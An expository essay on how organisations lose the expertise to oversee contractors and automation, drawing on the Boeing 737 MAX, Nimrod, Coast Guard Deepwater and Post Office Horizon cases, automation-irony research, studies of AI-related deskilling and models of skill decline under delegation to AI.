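The agency relaxed some of these controls in 2025. In May it renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. In September it again let the company issue some *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA had taken this task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA then issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which gave inspectors more time to watch production. In October the agency raised the monthly limit on MAX production to 42 aircraft.

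FAA inspectors issue half the certificates themselves, which gives them a regular sample of finished aircraft to compare with those that Boeing approves. This comparison would not have revealed the problem with MCAS, because every MAX had the same flawed design.

Representatives still face pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX to keep its delivery on schedule, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards.

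### Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment

The politicians who supervise regulators also need someone to explain technical subjects to them. From the early 1970s the US Congress had its own source of such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment. A board split equally between the two parties chose the topics. The staff consulted panels of scientists, companies and interest groups, and wrote the reports themselves. They produced about 750 in just over two decades, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

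Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, and a new Republican majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics said its reports took too long and other bodies could do the work. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber argued that the office had survived for years by staying neutral. Neutrality made it useful to both parties, but it also meant few members had a strong reason to fight for it.

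Lawmakers still had plenty of lobbyists to ask. Lee Drutman calculated in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that corporations reported spending about $2.6 billion a year on lobbying, more than the roughly $2 billion it cost to run the House and Senate. Lobbyists often provide accurate and useful information, and an aide with a week to master a subject may welcome it. But the aide has to know enough to notice what a lobbyist has left out.

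Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found signs of the effect in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). They asked senior congressional aides what their constituents thought about several issues and compared the answers with opinion data. The aides were often far off, and those who relied most on business and conservative groups for policy information were the least accurate. The study does not show that these groups caused the errors, since aides may seek out groups that already share their views. It also measured knowledge of public opinion rather than of technology.

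Nobody has isolated the effect of closing the office. In the same period Congress cut the staff of House committees by about a third and reduced its main audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, so it lost several sources of advice at once. Lawmakers had also ignored many of the office's reports.

Congress has since rebuilt some of this capacity. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, in a study Congress had requested, recommended strengthening existing advisory bodies instead of reopening the old office. The new team's analysts also learn much of what they know from companies and outside specialists, but they work for Congress and can compare one company's account with another's.

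## Organisations that outsourced the ability to judge the work

The FAA had too few engineers, but they could probably have understood the 737 MAX's software if they had seen the whole design. An organisation that contracts out technical work for long enough may no longer employ anyone who can understand that work. This usually happens through a series of decisions that each looked sensible and saved money.

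### How the knowledge leaves

Imagine a ministry with 20 engineers who inspect and repair its bridges. A contractor offers to do the work for less, and the ministry accepts. Most of the engineers join the contractor, retire or move to other jobs. The ministry keeps four to manage the contract, and they spend their days on invoices, deadlines and performance targets.

For some years this works well. The four used to inspect bridges themselves, so they can tell when a report looks wrong. Then they leave too. The ministry has no bridge work to train anybody on, so their replacements are contract managers who have never inspected a bridge. When the contract comes up for renewal, the ministry needs a specification, and the only people who know enough to write one work for the contractor.

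The savings from outsourcing appear in the first year's budget, but the loss of expertise comes later. If a ministry starts with 20 experts, loses a tenth of those remaining each year and recruits nobody, it has 13 after four years and seven after ten. Those seven are also less able to judge the work, because they have not done it for a decade.

A buyer will probably notice that it can no longer write a specification, because bidders will ask questions that nobody can answer, but it may not notice until something breaks that it can no longer recognise a bad result.

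### The intelligent customer

British nuclear regulators expect the companies they license to be *intelligent customers*, which buy in work but keep enough expertise to specify it and judge the result. Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"* quotes the regulator's guidance that a company should understand the limits of a contractor's safety analysis and be able to challenge it. The article also suggests asking whether you could do the work yourself if the contractor disappeared, and when you last did it.

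Judging technical work draws on experience that goes out of date. An engineer who traced a fuel leak last month knows which parts of a safety analysis are likely to be guesswork and how long it takes to do one properly. She may also notice that it leaves out a fault she sees every winter. A former engineer who has managed contracts for ten years will remember the principles but may not know the current tools or how people now cut corners. A general manager can check that the report has all its chapters, but probably not whether the analysis is sound.

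An organisation doesn't need many people who can judge the work it buys. A company that buys one heat-flow calculation a year may need only two employees who could have done it. But those employees need real work to stay in practice, so an intelligent customer has to do some work in-house that it could have bought more cheaply.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air pipe. The danger came from design changes that the manufacturers had made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

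The Ministry of Defence had recently had a good chance to find it. From September 2002, regulations required every military aircraft to have a *safety case*, which identifies the hazards that could destroy the aircraft and shows how the operator controls them. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's own Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

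Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately withheld how much remained open. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

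Counting the open hazards took no engineering training, so part of this failure was that people had stopped checking. The last step did require expertise, when somebody in the ministry decided that fuel pipes near a source of intense heat, in a bay without a fire suppression system, were an acceptable risk. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage and had "outsourced its thinking".

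A chapter of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998–2006)*, describes how the ministry lost expertise. Until 2000 the RAF had a Chief Engineer, who regularly made the officers in charge of each aircraft type defend its airworthiness in front of senior engineers. A former official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" if you didn't know exactly what was happening to your fleet. The ministry abolished the post, and the reviews stopped. It also cut the staff who analysed maintenance records, so project teams became much less able to spot trends in defects and could not afford to buy the analysis elsewhere.

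Some officials came to think that many posts no longer needed an engineer, partly because industry was doing more of the support work. From 2002 to 2005 the RAF's project team leaders reported directly to a navigator, a supply officer, a pilot and finally an engineer.

The ministry also did not use the knowledge of the crews and maintenance engineers at RAF Kinloss. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the base had helped to draw up the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

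Outsourcing was only one cause of the accident. The organisation responsible for the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while supporting two wars. The Nimrod's replacement was late, and nearly everybody assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe. The RAF's own engineers had also worked with the design for most of that time without removing the danger, even when the Chief Engineer's reviews were strictest. The ministry paid for a fresh assessment of the aircraft and could not tell that it hadn't received one, but the old in-house system might not have saved XV230 either.

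Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator and the armed services write their own safety cases, with a large role for crews and maintainers. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

The review also compared the accident with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A block of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) explains that engineers at Boeing, a shuttle contractor, estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Its creators had tested it on debris of up to about 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200. The program predicted serious damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. NASA's managers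 accepted their reassuring conclusion. NASA still had engineers of its own who doubted it and asked for pictures of the wing, but the managers preferred the contractor's answer and did not pursue the request.

### How the Coast Guard bought boats it could not use

In 2002 the US Coast Guard began Deepwater, a programme to replace or modernise its ocean-going ships, its aircraft and the electronics that connected them. It originally planned to spend about $17 billion over 20 years. It did not have the staff to manage so much at once, so it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman as *lead systems integrator*, a company that works out what the customer needs, designs it, and builds it or picks the firms that will.

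The joint venture therefore advised the Coast Guard on what to buy and was also the seller. One of its early projects was to lengthen the Coast Guard's 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet. The plan covered 49 boats, according to a memorandum by Richard Skinner, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project, U.S. Coast Guard* (2007). The hull of the first converted boat buckled in 2004. The Coast Guard stopped the conversions after eight boats, restricted the use of those eight and tried to strengthen them. In November 2006 it withdrew all eight from normal operations, according to *Coast Guard* (2007), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Coast Guard had spent nearly $100 million on them.

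The loss of eight boats also left fewer to patrol the coast. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that a spending bill before Congress that spring included $30 million for four new patrol boats to narrow the gap.

From 2004, GAO warned the Coast Guard about the teams responsible for managing the programme and overseeing the contractor. In February 2006 a complaint to Skinner's office alleged safety and security flaws in the converted boats. The Justice Department later sued Bollinger, the shipyard that had done the conversions, alleging that it had given the Coast Guard figures that greatly overstated the strength of the longer hulls. Bollinger settled for $8.5 million in 2015, before any trial. Whoever was to blame for the figures, the Coast Guard had paid for eight conversions without confirming for itself that the hulls were strong enough.

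In April 2007 the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, announced that it would take over as integrator. This took several years and involved much more than cancelling a contract:

- The Coast Guard brought its scattered purchasing offices together in one directorate.
- It gave its own engineers authority over technical standards, so that a programme manager in a hurry could not easily overrule them.
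- It recruited staff and borrowed expertise from the Navy. In 2009 about one in six of its purchasing posts was still vacant.
- It started to buy ships in separate competitions instead of through a single company.

For its replacement patrol boat, the Coast Guard dropped the integrator's experimental design, held a competition and chose a boat based on an existing Dutch one. Bollinger won, and the first boat entered service in 2012, with dozens more since. The same shipyard did much better work for a customer that had decided what it wanted and could check what it got, although a proven design must also have helped.

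The recovery was incomplete. In late 2025 gCaptain's *GAO finds Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter program mired in problems* reported that a later shipbuilding programme would cost $17.6 billion and that neither of its two shipyards had delivered a vessel. After taking back control, the Coast Guard had made some bad decisions of its own, such as letting the shipyards start building before they had finished the design. Defense.info's *The Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter Program* points out that the Coast Guard still has no organisation of its own for supervising shipyards and relies on the Navy and a Defense Department agency.

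### What the Post Office knew about Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, a computer system that kept the accounts of its branches. A subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied the system. Faults in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the self-employed postmasters who ran most branches make up the losses, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and thousands of others had to answer for losses that did not exist, according to the *Introduction* (2025) to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report.

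On paper, the Post Office started out as an intelligent customer of Fujitsu, which supplied the equipment and ran the system as a service. A statement by Keith Baines of the Post Office, which counsel read to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023), describes both a specification that covered the integrity of the financial data and a formal process of reviews and tests before the system went into wide use. But Jeremy Folkes, who worked on technical assurance for the Post Office in the 1990s, told the inquiry that the supplier had withheld much of the design because it believed the contract made the design its own business.

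The Post Office's senior managers were poorly placed to notice the difference. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office admitted that they had little experience or understanding of information technology at the time. It regretted that reliance on Fujitsu, and belief in Horizon, had been "allowed to take root". Unlike the RAF, which had lost expertise it once had, the Post Office's leaders apparently never had much.

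When people questioned Horizon, Post Office executives sought answers from those who depended on it. In 2010 the Post Office commissioned an internal review. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* reports that the reviewer did not investigate the alleged faults, but asked the IT team and Fujitsu's staff, who assured him that the system was reliable. Lesley Sewell, a former chief information officer, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that she relied on her chief technology officer for technical input, and that the technology officer worked closely with suppliers including Fujitsu.

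Even Fujitsu's own expert relied partly on others. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer whose evidence supported prosecutions, stated in 2010 that no external system could alter a branch's accounts without the user's knowledge. The BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry* reports that he knew Fujitsu staff could access the accounts remotely, but thought it happened rarely and left a visible trail. He based this on "informal chats" with colleagues, so an executive who traced the assurance to its source would have found an unrecorded conversation between engineers. Jenkins said he learned the true extent of his colleagues' access only during a court case in 2018.

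The Institute of Directors' *The Post Office Scandal* (2024) criticises the board for relying too heavily on reassurances from managers and lawyers. But ignorance is only part of the explanation. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge chairing the inquiry, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could produce false losses. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". One possible reason appears in the 2010 review, whose author warned that the Post Office would have to tell the courts about any independent investigation, and that visible doubts about Horizon might halt its prosecutions.

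Two governance experts advised the inquiry on how the board had worked. The Post Office Project's summary of their report says that executives gave the board "limited and partial" information and did not pass on an important legal opinion about Jenkins's evidence. The experts did not think the Post Office had lacked access to specialists, since it had commissioned plenty of advice. But a board also needs somebody who understands the advice and will tell it bad news.

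The Post Office also had thousands of independent observers in its postmasters, who knew what had gone through their own tills. They began to complain about false losses almost as soon as Horizon arrived, but the Post Office treated many of these complaints as excuses from dishonest or careless people. Under pressure from members of Parliament, it hired a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, which reported in 2013 on two software defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office ended the firm's work in 2015.

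The inquiry has not yet published its conclusions about what individual executives knew. Its first volume, from July 2025, deals mainly with the victims' suffering and compensation. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated 8 July, the chair said that five more volumes would appear together and that he was still some months from finishing. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in the second and third volumes. In November 2026 the inquiry's website still had only the first volume.

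The Post Office has found it hard to leave its supplier. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust", but branches still use a later version. In Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, two former Post Office leaders criticise the governance of the project to replace Horizon.

### What a competent buyer is worth

Inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often a buyer without experts gets good results. Economists have tried to measure the value of competent buyers across large numbers of contracts.

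Francesco Decarolis and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, combined data on US federal contracts for services and construction with a survey in which government employees rate their colleagues' skills and cooperation. Competent offices might get easier contracts, so the researchers looked at offices where employees had died, since a death removes skill for reasons unrelated to the contracts. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. They estimated that if every office had been as competent as NASA's, which were in roughly the top tenth, delays would have fallen by 4.8 million days and cost overruns by $6.7 billion over the period they studied.

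This is fairly strong evidence that the buyer's staff matter, although a colleague's death can disrupt an office in ways other than the loss of skill. It is weaker evidence about whether the buyer can judge the work, because the study measured time, cost and changes to contracts, and a safety case can be worthless even if it is delivered on time and at the agreed price.

*Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), by Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery, compares survey answers from state transport officials and road builders across the United States with what each state paid to resurface its roads. One more transport department employee per thousand residents was associated with costs about a quarter lower, though that would be a very large increase in staff for most states. Costs were also almost a fifth higher where concern about the expense of consultants was one standard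 deviation greater, which is roughly the gap between an average state and one in the top sixth.

These are correlations. A state that runs its roads well may keep more engineers and also do many other things right, and a state with difficult projects may need more consultants. But the road builders gave a plausible reason for the pattern, which is that poor plans lead to changes during construction, and contractors who expect changes bid higher.

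Eric Goldwyn and colleagues at New York University found a similar pattern in their Transit Costs Project (2023), which compared urban railways in several countries. In Boston, a handful of public employees oversaw a tram extension whose expected cost reached about $3 billion in 2015. The transport authority stopped the project, hired an experienced manager, built a larger team and finished a simpler version for about $2.3 billion. Some of the saving came from plainer stations, as the new team knew which features the line could do without.

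### When buying in the work pays off

Most outsourcing causes no scandal, and economists can explain well when it should work. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, compares a private contractor with a public employee running the same service. Both can look for ways to cut costs, which may harm quality, and for ways to improve quality. Because no contract can cover everything, the contractor can cut costs without asking and keep the savings, but has to negotiate a higher price for an improvement. The employee needs the government's approval for either change and receives a smaller share of the benefit, because the government could carry out much of the idea without the employee.

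Suppose a new method saves a contractor 10, reduces the value of the service by 7 and takes effort worth 5 to develop. The overall result is a loss of 2 (10 − 7 − 5 = −2), but the contractor gains 5 and so develops it. Now suppose an improvement to the service is worth 20 and takes effort worth 8. The contractor bargains for half of the 20, gains 2 and develops it too. An employee who can expect only 30% of any net benefit, before subtracting effort, would receive 0.9 for the new method and 6 for the improvement. Both amounts are less than the effort required, so the employee would pursue neither.

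Outsourcing therefore looks best where new ideas matter and where a contract, or the threat of losing customers, can stop the contractor from cutting costs in harmful ways. Public provision looks better where such cuts could do serious damage and are hard to rule out in a contract. Hart and colleagues think the case for private firms is strong in refuse collection and weak in policing.

Much of the evidence on outsourcing comes from refuse collection. Simon Domberger and colleagues found in *Competitive Tendering and Efficiency* (1986) that English and Welsh councils paid about 22% less where a private firm had won the work in open competition, and about 17% less where the council's own workers had won it. Most of the saving therefore came from the competition. Germà Bel and colleagues later pooled many studies of water and waste services in *Is Private Production of Public Services Cheaper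 than Public Production?* (2010) and found no systematic saving from private provision.

Armed forces have further reasons to use contractors. RUSI's *Contractorisation of UK Defence* lists the need to maintain the ability to fight abroad and to invest in equipment, as well as lower costs. The contractors do not seem to make unusual profits. MacDonald's thesis, *Economics of Military Outsourcing*, found that they did no better financially than similar firms in other markets. It also found that most parts of the market had room for effective competition, though mergers could reduce it.

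Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see how good the service is, even if they couldn't prove it in court. A buyer that has lost its experts cannot judge the quality, so the model's advantages disappear. Suppose a change would save the contractor 10 but do 15 worth of damage to the buyer. A buyer that understood this could pay the contractor 12 not to make the change, and both would be better off. A buyer that doesn't notice the damage will not make the offer, nor will it pay extra for an improvement it cannot recognise.

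In *The Big Con* (2023), a critique of the consulting industry, Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that governments and companies learn by doing, so an organisation that hires consultants for its difficult work loses the practice it would need to manage without them next time. Theodore Agnew, a British minister responsible for government efficiency, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its ablest people of interesting work.

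The argument is plausible, and it describes the Ministry of Defence quite well. But the book relies mainly on cases that went wrong, and cause can run the other way, because an organisation that already lacks skills has more reason to hire consultants. The Post Office fits that description better. Consultants can also leave skills behind. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile factories free help from a consulting firm, which taught managers to track defects, stock and maintenance. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Unlike BAE, whose task was to produce a document, the firm was there to teach the factories' own managers.

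### Hollowing or ordinary specialisation

Every organisation depends on work it could not do itself. Airlines don't design their own engines, and few hospitals could build a scanner. This dependence isn't worrying, because they can judge the equipment by using it. An engine that burns too much fuel shows up in the accounts within months. Relying on outsiders is riskier where failures are rare or slow to appear. A Nimrod aircraft with a dangerous fuel system could fly for decades, and until the fire, a bad safety case looked much like a good one.

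It also matters whether others can judge the work for the buyer. An airline benefits from the experience of hundreds of others that use the same engine, and from regulators and insurers that have their own reasons to examine it closely. The Post Office was the only user of Horizon, so it had no other customers' experience to draw on. QinetiQ was supposed to provide a second opinion on the Nimrod, but it signed off without reading the reports, and the ministry was in no position to notice.

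Outsourcing is even riskier when the buyer also lets others decide what to buy or whether the result is acceptable. The Coast Guard had bought ships from private yards for decades before Deepwater, but the trouble started when it also handed over the decision about which ships it needed. A buyer who keeps those decisions can survive a bad supplier, as long as the people making them know enough.

Some organisations can replace lost expertise much more easily than others. The Coast Guard could borrow naval engineers and recruit people who had worked on ships elsewhere, because many organisations build and run ships. The Post Office would have found this harder, because the people who understood the code of its Horizon system worked for Fujitsu, the supplier.

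## How supervisors lose skill and attention when they stop doing the work

An organisation can lose expertise when its experts retire or join a contractor, but also when they stay and stop doing the work, because they become worse at judging it. Psychologists have studied this problem since engineers began to automate factories and cockpits, and many still start from a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London.

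### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that when a computer takes over the controls of an industrial plant, the operators are left to watch the computer and step in if something goes wrong. Designers often automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate.

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She based this on work by Norman Mackworth, who asked people to watch a pointer ticking round a dial and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and one in four after that. So attention declines within a single shift, though it doesn't disappear. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much because,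 as Bainbridge writes, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Skill fades more slowly than attention. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who only watches eventually becomes a beginner again. In an emergency, that operator may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also forget how the plant works, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results.

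Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time for this. An alarm can restore attention in seconds, and a careful look around can bring an operator up to date within an hour, but lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

Two of Bainbridge's ironies apply well beyond factories. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and their successors will have no chance to learn those skills that way. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require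 the most spending on training.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In February 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The crew knew about the engine but did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, where the flight had started, so tiredness may have contributed. A lecture published by NASA distinguishes failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what it is, and uses this flight as an example of the first.

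### Experiments on taking over

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the slow, poor response of people who must take over from a machine. Endsley, who divided situational awareness into perception, comprehension and projection, tested it with Esin Kiris in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends a choice. The five levels of help ranged from none to a program that decided and acted by itself. The program then failed, and all the participants had to make the decisions without it.

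People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had worked with partial automation were slowed less. The full-automation group perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Centro's directors had the same trouble with their loan schedule. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had switched from working things out to passively reading the program's answers. Loss of skill is unlikely to explain the result, because the experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to navigate.

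More automation does not always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task while a computer handled different parts of it. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the decisions, but people then recovered less well when it failed. When the computer chose between the options, people had less work and were more aware of the situation, perhaps because they had more time to look around.

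Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). On average, more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but it lowered awareness and worsened performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when a system moved from analysing information to selecting an action. This average conflicts with what Endsley and Kaber found about automated choices, so the details of the task probably matter a lot.

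In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, Endsley described an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when they need to.

### What months without practice do

Evidence about skill has to come from people who have used automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation a piece at a time. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly still good. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had worried about both physical control and knowledge. On this evidence physical control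 lasts better, but supervisors depend more on the mental skills.

The best-known medical study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI program to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

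Something other than the doctors' skill may have changed between the two periods, since this was not a controlled trial of deskilling. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower share than they had found without it in the first. If the doctors had become worse at looking, AI might have made up half of the loss. But heavier workloads or healthier patients would also have lowered the second period's detection rates, both with and without AI.

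Each of the doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months seems a short time to lose the skill. They may instead have got used to a program that marks suspicious spots, and searched less carefully on days without it. Such a lapse of attention might disappear within weeks if the centres removed the program, but the study did not follow the doctors long enough to tell.

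AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which anyone supervising an AI programmer has to do. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

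This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study because participants were randomly assigned, but it covered only one short session and a quiz taken straight afterwards. It did not test whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, although this may be because they were keener to learn.

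In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar contrast among high-school students. After four 90-minute sessions with unrestricted access to GPT-4, students scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than those who had studied without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

People may also lose confidence in their own checking. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. The share who thought they could solve such a problem by themselves fell from 90% to 72.7%.

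These figures are too weak to show that anyone lost skill. Between 21 and 36 people answered each time, some joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. The fall from 85.7% to 68.1% is a change from about 18 of 21 people in the first survey to about 15 of 22 in the last, which could easily be chance. The survey also asked about confidence, and a drop in confidence can be an improvement. Some participants may have become more realistic, since only 47.8% solved the hardest of four test problems in the last survey.

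### How declining skill leads to more delegation

Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to check a program written by an AI agent, and always finds any serious error. One program in 15 has such an error, and a missed one takes ten hours to repair. Each check is worth doing because it saves an average of 40 minutes of repair. After a year of writing little code, she needs 50 minutes and finds only three in four serious errors. A check now takes longer than the 30 minutes of repair it saves on average, so she sensibly stops checking. She then gets even less practice, which would make it harder to start again.

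The models of checking by Aghion and Tirole and by Huang and colleagues leave this out, because they treat each decision separately. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let skill and delegation change together. A user faces a long series of similar tasks, does some and delegates the rest. Write s for the user's skill and a for the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and p for the share of tasks that the user delegates. Skill then changes at the rate

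ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the user still does, 1 − p, and with how much they have left to learn, 1 − s. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share they delegate, p, and the skill they have to lose, s. Δ sets how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn, and the factor s(1 − s) slows all change when s is near 0 or 1.

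Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how bad the user's work is, and (1 − a)² measures how bad the AI's work is. Users delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

A user who keeps p fixed always ends up at the same level of skill, wherever they start. If p responds to results, the user either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It slopes upwards, so more skilled users can safely delegate more.

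Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with a = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, and a user who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. At that skill level, the boundary is about 24% delegation. The table follows this user, a second who starts by delegating 20%, and a third with no AI. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Starts at 30%: skill | Starts at 30%: delegates | Starts at 20%: skill | Starts at 20%: delegates | No AI: skill |
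|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.55 | 22% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 78% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 97% | 0.69 | 8% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.11 | almost 100% | 0.76 | 3% | 0.89 |

The user who starts at 30% gets slightly better at first, but delegation gradually increases, and shortly before time 2 forgetting begins to outweigh learning. The user who starts at 20% overtakes the AI just before time 2 and delegates less and less from then on.

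A user whose skill is declining gets no warning from their results. At the start, delegating 30% of tasks reduces the average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. After about a quarter of a time unit, someone working without AI would be doing better, but the user cannot see the skill they would have had. They can only compare the AI's work with their own, and because the AI's is better at every point, delegating a little more always looks right.

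The decline comes from letting delegation change with performance, not from moderate delegation itself. A user who started with the same skill of 0.4 but held delegation at 30% would settle at about 0.54.

A better AI makes decline more likely. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never raises the boundary. If the AI's skill a is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the user who starts at 20% also declines. As a approaches 1, nearly every starting point leads to full delegation, though the user's output hardly suffers because the AI's work is then almost perfect.

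The model is meant to illustrate a pattern, and nobody has fitted it to real users. It also leaves out supervision, since its users never check the AI's work. Instead, an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, gives them accurate feedback on all the work. But a supervisor whose skill is fading has to judge the AI's work alone and may come to overrate it. In a variant of the model where users overestimate the AI, more of them decline.

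### A claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use similar equations for a whole society and draw much bolder conclusions. H is human capability, D the share of tasks people delegate and K the capability of AI:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β·H·D

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ·D(1 − D)D̄

The first equation again sets learning against forgetting. A small number, ε, lets people with no skill start learning again. In the second, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate, since D̄ is the average delegation across the population.

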